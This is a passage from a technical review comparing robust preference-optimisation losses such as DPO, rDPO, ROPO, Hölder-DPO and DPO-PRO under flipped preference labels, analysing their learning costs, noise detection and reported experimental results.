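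*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that most margins are small. It plots the reward margins of UltraFeedback pairs for a Mistral model, and a large majority are close to zero. The paper uses SimPO, a relative of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length and drops the reference model, so its margins aren't on the same scale as DPO's. Sun and colleagues concluded that training methods need to handle such ambiguous pairs better. Their method gives pairs with large positive margins a higher target, which increases their weight, and gives ambiguous pairs a lower one.

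### Costs that come from the noise itself

Random label flips at rate η slow learning with a symmetric loss by the factor 1 − 2η. DPO's net push shrinks by the same factor at a margin of zero and by a greater share at larger margins, so the slowdown is not specific to robust losses.

A symmetric loss such as the sigmoid loss can learn faster than DPO on ordinary pairs. If 20 per cent of a group's labels are flipped and both losses start with a weight of 0.5, DPO takes 6.6 units of time to raise the common margin from 0 to 1, while the sigmoid loss takes 3.6. DPO is slower because its net push shrinks towards zero as the margin nears 1.39.

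rDPO's cost is in data instead of steps. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error of the trained model by a multiple of

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

where d is the number of parameters, n the number of pairs and ε the known flip rate. To keep this bound fixed as ε rises, n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 2.8 at 20 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. More passes over the same pairs cannot make up for the missing labels.

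Much of this factor is unavoidable, whatever the loss. If annotators prefer one response with probability p, and we estimate p by counting n labels and correcting for a known flip rate η, the variance of the estimate is q(1 − q)/[n(1 − 2η)²], where q = η + (1 − 2η)p is the probability that a recorded label favours that response. At p = ½ this is 1/(1 − 2η)² times the variance with clean labels. At p = 0.9 and η = 0.2 it is about six times the clean variance. A redescending loss cannot restore the lost information and can only stop the wrong labels from doing more damage than their number warrants.

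### What the optimiser hides

All these times assume plain gradient descent, in which doubling the loss doubles every step. Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the loss, because it divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, does the same. The peak weights, 0.25 for the sigmoid loss and approaching 1 for DPO, are therefore almost useless for predicting how fast each loss learns in practice.

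Adam rescales only the combined gradient of a batch, so it cannot undo a change in the pairs' relative weights. Under DPO, a pair at z = −4 has 1.96 times the weight of an undecided pair. Under the sigmoid loss it has 0.07 times that weight, which is 28 times smaller. For a parameter that only this pair affects, Adam would largely cancel the exponential slowdown, because it would divide a small gradient by an equally small number. That case is probably unusual, since fine-tuning a language model changes parameters that all pairs share.

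Which loss learns faster therefore depends on the pairs. When the two losses have equal weights at z = 0, the sigmoid loss moves the noisy group from 0 to 1 in about half of DPO's time, but it takes 31 units of time to move a single hard pair from −4 to 0, compared with DPO's 5. An overall learning curve would mix the two effects in proportions that depend on the data.

Liang and colleagues found that ROPO's performance hardly depends on α between 6 and 30, and they attribute this to the overall scale of the loss, which changes little over that range. With an adaptive optimiser, the scale would matter little anyway. But raising α from 6 to 30 lowers the weight on strongly contradicted labels from about half of the peak weight to an eighth. Since this hardly affected performance, it suggests that few pairs in their data had very negative margins, or that the harm from down-weighting the hard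 pairs among them roughly offset the benefit from down-weighting the mislabelled ones.

The choice of learning rate can also affect these comparisons. Gao and colleagues tuned the rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for their other data orderings. In a separate test, changing the rate neither removed nor delayed the drop caused by hard pairs. Liang and colleagues tuned the rate for each method on data without added label flips, then kept those rates for the noisy conditions. This is fairer than using one rate for every method, but the best rate may depend on the noise, because a model trained at a lower rate or for less time memorises less.

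### Can the size of the loss reveal wrong labels?

If a high loss were a reliable sign of a wrong label, one could remove the wrong labels and keep DPO's full weight on hard pairs. Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid part of their loss is much better suited to this than DPO's loss is. They consider a correctly labelled pair and a flipped one, and ask how close a model must be to its optimum for the flipped pair to be certain to have the higher loss. Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of annotators who prefer the better response in each pair, and δ the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities. For DPO, their Theorem 3.3 requires

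δ < (1 − 2η)(P₁ + P₂ − 1)/2.

When 30 per cent of labels are flipped and agreement on both pairs is 60 per cent, δ must be below 0.04. For the sigmoid loss, Theorem 3.5 requires only δ < 0.5.

The two conditions measure distance from different optima. For these pairs, DPO's optimum is a predicted probability of 0.54 and the sigmoid loss's is 1. Four points below the first and 50 points below the second are both 0.50, so both theorems require the model to give the better response a probability above one half. Any loss that falls as the labelled margin rises is higher for the flipped pair than for the correctly labelled one exactly when m₁ + m₂ > 0, where m₁ and m₂ are the two true margins. For a fixed model, DPO's loss, the sigmoid loss and their combination in ROPO therefore all rank the pairs in the same order.

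Any advantage in detection must therefore come from the model that each loss produces. Liang and colleagues report a large one. After training with ROPO, flipped labels made up 60 per cent of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss, compared with about 34 per cent after training with DPO. The most likely reason is that DPO memorises more of the wrong labels. Once it has learned the general pattern, it fits wrong labels faster than right ones, which lowers their loss and makes them harder to detect. ROPO gives wrong labels less weight, so more of them keep a high loss.

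Even when 60 per cent of the pairs a filter drops are flipped, it also removes many unflipped pairs. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs have flipped labels and the filter drops the 20 pairs with the highest loss. At 60 per cent, it removes 12 flipped pairs and 8 unflipped ones, leaving a flip rate of 10 per cent among the remaining 80. At 34 per cent, it removes about 7 flipped pairs and 13 unflipped ones, leaving a flip rate of 16.5 per cent. The unflipped pairs it drops are the hard ones and those on which annotators disagree. ROPO's exaggerated confidence makes the filter more likely to drop the second kind, because a model that turns a 60–40 preference into a prediction of 88 per cent gives every genuine minority label a high loss.

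The held-out losses that Gao and colleagues computed avoid memorisation, since no model scores a pair it trained on. These losses still cannot be used to tell a hard pair from a mislabelled one, and computing them requires training six additional models. A smaller model could score the pairs with less compute, but when Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the result was somewhat worse than with the larger model's own ranking.

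### Starting with DPO and switching later

A natural way to reduce the slowdown is to start with DPO and switch to a redescending loss once the model's disagreement with a label is useful evidence that the label is wrong. Switching while margins are near zero would change little, because every loss then acts mainly through its slope at zero. The switch starts to matter once some pairs have clearly negative margins. By the break-even rule, the time to switch is when the model's accuracy passes 1 − η.

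A DPO phase long enough to learn an isolated hard pair would also memorise an isolated wrong label at the same margin. The schedule helps only because hard pairs often share features. DPO learns shared features first, so it can correct a mistaken general pattern, such as a preference for fluent but false summaries, well before it memorises many random wrong labels, which have no common pattern to speed up learning.

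If the switch comes too late, the model may already have memorised some wrong labels. These have positive margins, and a redescending loss does not push the margins back down, as Olmin and Lindsten found when they switched losses late in the training of their image classifiers. For DPO on noisy data, the per-epoch win rates that Liang and colleagues report suggest that the harm begins after the first pass, so switching at or before that point seems more promising than switching near the end.

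CompassDPO follows such a schedule, leaving the labels alone for the first 30 per cent of training. POWER-DL shifts each label gradually during training, so the model has to learn a hard pair before its label has drifted too far. Rashidinejad and Tian developed this method for good responses that appear rarely in the data and lose a comparison by chance. Few other pairs exist to correct such a label, so waiting for the model to contradict it would not help. In an example with three possible responses and a reference model that is already the best available, they prove that DPO has at least about a 10 per cent chance of lowering the average reward by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their reported gains over DPO come from moving labels together with a different training objective, so they do not show how much the timing alone helps.

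Gao and colleagues tested roughly the reverse schedule in their sorted training runs, which excluded hard pairs at first and gave them DPO's full weight at the end. Performance rose while the pairs were easy and fell once training reached the hardest ones. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not prevent the fall, so forgetting the easy pairs is an unlikely cause. For models of that size, full weight on the hardest pairs hurt performance even after the model had learned the easy ones, but the runs do not show whether the same pairs would have been useful at the start.

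## What the experiments show

In most tests of robust losses, researchers swap a random share of the labels in a preference dataset, train a model with each loss, and have another model judge the outputs. The tests from 2024 used models with at most 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, and the largest model in the later work below has 12 billion. The results are therefore better evidence of how the losses compare with each other than of how much the choice of loss would matter in a far larger model.

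### What happens when only the loss changes

The most direct measurement of the trade-off comes from an ablation by Liang and colleagues, who trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and added the parts of ROPO one at a time. They scored each model on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

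| Training method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and resampling | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

On its own, the changed loss does 1.4 points worse without added flips and 3.7 points better when 40 per cent of labels are flipped. Linear interpolation between the first two columns suggests the two losses would perform equally at about 10 per cent added flips. If 10 per cent of UltraFeedback's labels were already wrong, 18 per cent would then be wrong in total.

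With 805 prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.5 points in the first column and 1.8 in the last, if we treat the two scores as independent. The drop in the first column is therefore within chance, and the gain in the last is about two standard errors. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Liang and colleagues took the DPO score without added flips from the published result for Zephyr-7B-β, a public model that other researchers had trained with DPO on the same dataset. The first column therefore compares two training recipes as well as two losses, which makes the drop less trustworthy than the gain at 40 per cent.

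Liang and colleagues' own table doesn't support their claims that every component improves performance and that filtering is the most effective. At 40 per cent flips, the full method leads DPO by 5.0 points. The loss contributes 3.7 of these and filtering 1.7, while resampling takes away 0.4. Resampling helped most without added flips, when there were the fewest wrong labels. It alone contributed 1.6 points there, though the full method led by only 0.5.

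### ROPO's larger leads

The full method's lead is far bigger on TL;DR. With no added flips, Mistral-7B won 79.0 per cent of comparisons when trained with ROPO and 63.0 per cent when trained with DPO. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, it won 75.8 per cent with ROPO and 49.6 per cent with DPO. For Llama-2-7B, the gap grew from 22 percentage points to 44.

ROPO also leads when no flips are added, and Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original dataset contains a lot of noise. The resampling step could also explain the lead. It marks an original summary as better than one the model has just written, and the judge later compares the model's summaries with original ones. Resampling therefore trains the model for almost the same comparison, whether or not any labels are wrong. The ablation doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covers only UltraFeedback. The scores by epoch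 don't show it either. Llama-2-7B was already 25 points ahead with ROPO after one pass through the TL;DR data without added flips. That is early for memorised labels to be the cause, but it may also be too early for resampling, depending on when the first round of filtering took place.

In the same experiments, randomly flipping 40 per cent of labels lowered DPO's win rate by 10 points on average across two models and three datasets (the third is Alpaca Comparison, 52,000 prompts with answers scored by GPT-4). The drops ranged from 4 to 22 points. Liang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both motivate their work with a larger effect reported by Gao, Alon and Metzler, who say that 10 points of extra noise can lower the win rate by 30 per cent. In Liang and colleagues' own data, 20 points of extra noise lowered the win rate by between 2 and 25 per cent of its starting value. DPO tolerates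 random flips fairly well on most of these tasks, which is consistent with Im and Li's analysis of early training.

### Why rDPO does so well in one paper and not in another

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews from IMDb. GPT2-large, a 2019 model, had to continue reviews in a positive tone from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier chose the better of two continuations and later scored the trained models. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 pairs for training and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average scores were 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. The classifier nearly always gives a score close to 0 or 1, so these averages are roughly the share of positive reviews.

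On this evidence, rDPO removes the whole effect of the flips. The table shows how the robust losses performed in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Each cell gives the method's average difference in win rate from DPO, in percentage points, across six combinations of model and dataset, followed by the number of combinations in which it beat DPO.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
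|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | −1.9 (0 of 6) | +1.2 (3 of 6) | +3.7 (6 of 6) |
| IPO | −1.1 (1 of 6) | +1.6 (4 of 6) | +1.5 (3 of 6) |
| cDPO | −5.4 (1 of 6) | −3.4 (2 of 6) | −2.7 (3 of 6) |
| ROPO, full method | +9.6 (6 of 6) | +14.8 (6 of 6) | +17.7 (6 of 6) |

Here rDPO recovers only part of what DPO loses. At 40 per cent added flips, it beats DPO by about half a point for Mistral-7B on both UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and most of its average gain comes from Llama-2-7B. In all six cases, rDPO does slightly worse than DPO without added flips and better at 40 per cent. On average, it breaks even with DPO at about 12 per cent added flips, close to the break-even point for ROPO's loss.

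A badly chosen ε is unlikely to explain rDPO's weaker results. Liang and colleagues searched for the best ε for every dataset and noise level but tuned the learning rate and β only on data without added flips, so rDPO got more tuning than DPO under noise. The search may explain rDPO's deficit in the first column, because the smallest ε tried was apparently 0.1, which excluded ε = 0, where rDPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

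Task difficulty is a better explanation. At this flip rate, rDPO needs 25 times as much data, so 10,000 IMDb pairs are equivalent to about 400 clean ones. That may well be enough to learn a single feature such as positive tone. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, equivalent to some 2,600 clean pairs, but its labels depend on accuracy, helpfulness, style and much else.

The IMDb score also favours losses that move the model far from the reference model, because the classifier gives positive reviews higher scores and applies no penalty for that distance. At this flip rate, DPO's best margin on a clear-cut pair is 0.41, while rDPO's has no fixed limit. Part of rDPO's lead may therefore come from moving the model further at the same β, and DPO with a smaller β might close some of the gap.

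Training length may matter too, because a longer run gives rDPO more time to memorise wrong labels. The IMDb runs processed 16 pairs per step for 1,000 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data, while Liang and colleagues trained for up to three passes. An experiment by Fujisawa and colleagues fits this idea. They rebuilt the IMDb test with the same model, filter and number of pairs, but trained for three passes and repeated each run with ten random seeds. At 40 per cent flips, their own loss, Hölder-DPO, scored 0.94, and they report that it beat every baseline, including rDPO. So rDPO must have scored below 0.94 in their runs, compared with 0.99 in the original paper. Different settings could also account for this, and in the original runs rDPO's score stayed at 0.99 from step 200 to step 1,000.

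The two papers' results for rDPO on real dialogue are closer than their headline figures make them look. Chowdhury and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic HH without adding flips, and used GPT-4 as the judge. They report that rDPO improved on the fine-tuned starting model's win rate by 51 per cent, DPO by 46 per cent and cDPO by 39 per cent. These improvements are relative, so if the starting model won 40 per cent of comparisons, rDPO would win about 60.5 per cent and DPO about 58.3 per cent. rDPO's lead of about 2 points here and its deficit of about 2 points in the other paper could both come from tuning, since Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε for rDPO on part of the test set.

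### The case of cDPO

In both papers, cDPO scores below DPO on average, as would be expected because it smooths already noisy labels a second time. But double smoothing alone doesn't explain how poorly cDPO did with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. There it won 76 per cent of comparisons without added flips and 59 per cent at a flip rate of 40 per cent, while IPO and rDPO stayed between 83 and 88 per cent.

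A coding error might explain the low UltraFeedback score. The cDPO formula in Liang and colleagues' appendix on baselines swaps its two weights, so the loss as printed would train the model to prefer the labelled loser. The results suggest that this is only a misprint. A reversed loss should do better as more labels are flipped, because it would train the model in the right direction on the flipped pairs, but cDPO's scores mostly fell as flips increased. The cause of the low score remains unclear.

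Label smoothing did better when Chowdhury and colleagues used it to train a separate reward model for RLHF on the IMDb data with 40 per cent of labels flipped. The resulting language model scored 0.87, compared with 0.78 without smoothing and 0.94 with their own correction. They describe these results as similar to those for DPO, but smoothing helped the reward model and hurt DPO. The DPO result for smoothing therefore doesn't carry over to reward models.

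### Hölder-DPO and cleaned data

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on larger models than the earlier papers did. They flipped 40 per cent of the preference labels in OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, and again had GPT-4 compare the models' outputs with the dataset's preferred responses.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
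| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

To save memory, the experiments used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and compressed the rest of the model. This limits how much a model can memorise, so the gaps might be wider with full training. The table has no column for unflipped labels, so it shows the benefit of a redescending loss but not its drawback.

The paper's other dialogue test used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic HH in which GPT-4's answers replace poor responses and serve as the labelled winners. With flip rates from 0 to 40 per cent, Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate for both small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. It also identified the flipped labels almost perfectly. But this dataset makes detection unusually easy. If the winner in most pairs is GPT-4's text and the loser is an older model's, the two differ in style, and the model can learn this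 difference from thousands of pairs before it memorises any of the flipped ones.

Detection is harder on the IMDb data. With 40 per cent of labels flipped and γ at its default of 2, the method marked 24 per cent of pairs as mislabelled, and 93 per cent of those were flipped. It found 55 per cent of the flips, and removing the marked pairs would leave a flip rate of 24 per cent among the rest. At γ = 6 it marked 41 per cent of pairs, and 83 per cent of those were flipped. Removing them would lower the remaining flip rate to about 10 per cent, but would also discard 11 per cent of the correctly labelled pairs. Choosing between values of γ would require knowing the true flip rate.

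The experiment most relevant to real datasets used the original Anthropic HH data, with no added label flips. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the pairs that Hölder-DPO had marked as mislabelled, about a quarter of the data, and retrained with each loss. Every method improved, and both DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data. The researchers explain that simpler losses can align a model more effectively once the labels are clean, which implies that Hölder-DPO can be at a disadvantage on clean data.

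It is unclear whether the removed labels were wrong, because the filter also discards hard and contested pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues had raised win rates by dropping hard pairs that they believed were mostly labelled correctly. To tell whether the filter helps by removing wrong labels or by removing hard pairs, someone would have to relabel a sample of the removed pairs by hand, or compare the filter with one that removes equally difficult pairs whose labels have been checked.

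### DPO-PRO and the price of caution

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested DPO-PRO, which guards against unfavourable preference probabilities. A parameter ρ sets how far these probabilities may lie from the recorded one. The researchers trained the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback for one epoch, using preference probabilities from a reward model instead of single labels. They simulated flips by mixing each probability with that of the reverse preference. The table gives the average reward of the trained models' answers.

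| Method | No added flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Dr. DPO | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 781 | 656 | 499 |

The most cautious DPO-PRO setting appears to show the trade-off, losing 96 points on clean data and gaining 99 under heavy noise. At 30 per cent flips, all three settings score below both DPO and Dr. DPO in Kim and colleagues' table, although they write that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward model's measures. The three settings also have lower win rates than both baselines at that noise level, whether the reward model or GPT-4o-mini is the judge.

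The heavy-noise column also does not test robustness in the usual sense, because a 60 per cent flip rate reverses most of the labels. A method that fits these labels closely should learn the opposite of what people want, so the safest method is one that learns nothing from them.

With 60 per cent flips and ρ = 0.1, the ideal DPO-PRO model is the reference model unchanged. Let q be the recorded probability that one response is better, and z the margin. For the values of q that occur here, DPO-PRO adds the penalty √(ρq(1 − q)) · |z| to DPO's loss. At z = 0 the gradient of DPO's loss has size |q − ½|, so the best margin is zero whenever the penalty's coefficient is larger than that. Every q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the gradient's size is at most 0.1, while the coefficient is at least about 0.155. The best margin is therefore zero on every pair.

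The score of 499 is therefore probably close to what the model scored before preference training. At ρ = 0.03 the best margin is zero unless a pair's true preference is above about 93 per cent, and the score is almost the same. If so, DPO fell to 400 because it learned the reversed preferences, and any method that trained less would have looked robust in this experiment.

The same condition explains why DPO-PRO performs worse on clean data. At ρ = 0.1 with no flipped labels, it gives a margin of zero to every pair on which preferences are split more evenly than about 65 to 35. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, that threshold rises to about 88 to 12. This protects the model against weak evidence, but most of the labels it ignores are correct.

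The gentler settings look better on clean data, where ρ = 0.008 scores 924. The improvement did not appear when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, with win rates of 43.2 per cent for that model and 43.8 per cent for DPO. The reward model that scores the answers appears to be the one that supplied the training preferences, so its scores partly measure how well each model has learned to produce answers that this reward model scores highly.

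Kim and colleagues ran a second test on a public health task, in which a language model wrote reward functions to decide which mothers in an Indian phone programme receive a live call from a health worker. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4o-mini judge the resulting policies. With no labels flipped, DPO won 55.0 per cent of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3 per cent. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, DPO fell to 45.0 per cent and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9 per cent. Flipped labels contain less information than correct ones, so they shouldn't nearly double a method's win rate. The dataset has only 190 prompts, and the change may be due more to the small test set and differences between training runs than to robustness.

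### Comparisons in which the authors have no stake

Each of these papers reports its own method as the best, or as the best under noise. Results can depend heavily on which paper reports them. On the IMDb test, rDPO matched clean training in its own paper but lost to a competing method in that method's paper. Comparisons between two baselines are less exposed to this bias, because the authors have little reason to favour either one.

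Dr. DPO does fairly well on that evidence. It beat DPO by 2.6 and 1.8 points in the OASST1 test. In the UltraFeedback test by Kim and colleagues, it beat DPO on all three measures with 30 per cent flips and on two of the three without flips. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, was 1.1 points higher than DPO's without flips and 2.7 points higher with 30 per cent. This is the best available evidence that a loss with a redescending weight can help without visibly hurting results on clean data, but it is modest because Kim and colleagues used a batch size of 2. Dr. DPO sets each pair's weight relative to its batch, so their runs barely tested the redescending property.

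rDPO has a more mixed record by the same standard. It beat DPO in all six comparisons at 40 per cent flips in the work of Liang and colleagues, but fell slightly behind it on OASST1 at the same flip rate.

### What random flips leave out

Real annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the worse response 27 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 1.8 per cent of the time when it is 4. Randomly flipping 20 per cent of labels affects both kinds of pair equally often, so it produces about eleven times as many wrong labels at a gap of 4 as annotators would. DPO and a redescending loss differ most on these labels. On close pairs, margins stay near zero, where all the losses behave alike. Tests with random flips therefore probably overstate how much a redescending loss helps with ordinary human errors.

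Systematic mistakes differ from random ones because they form a pattern that the model can learn. If annotators regularly prefer the longer answer, the model can learn to favour longer answers too, and a loss that depends only on the margin cannot discount wrong labels that match what the model has learned. Deliberately flipped labels can have the same effect when they cover a whole topic, so results with random flips are weak evidence about the attacks that Yang and colleagues set out to resist.

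To approximate real errors more closely, Xu and colleagues evaluate FA-DPO with simulated label flips whose probability depends on the pair. This test is less informative if the simulation chooses which pairs to flip using the length and perplexity of the responses, because that favours a method that predicts errors from those same features.

GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs in UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and it also judged the models that Liang and colleagues trained on them. This biases the evaluation in favour of models that have learned GPT-4's preferences, including any mistaken ones. TL;DR avoids this problem because its labels come from people.

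The experiments provide little direct evidence on learning speed. Chowdhury and colleagues report scores every 200 steps, but rDPO had already reached 0.99 by step 200, so any difference in speed came earlier. DPO's score on the same noisy data went from 0.93 to 0.72 and back to 0.88 between steps 200 and 600, which suggests that scores from a single run are too unstable for comparing speeds. Fujisawa and colleagues plot the IMDb score against training steps and find that the baselines level off early while Hölder-DPO keeps improving. This is consistent with a loss that resists memorisation, but an average over all prompts doesn't show whether rare, hard pairs took longer to learn. Measuring that would require tracking, for each loss, the margins of correctly labelled pairs that the model at first ranks wrongly.
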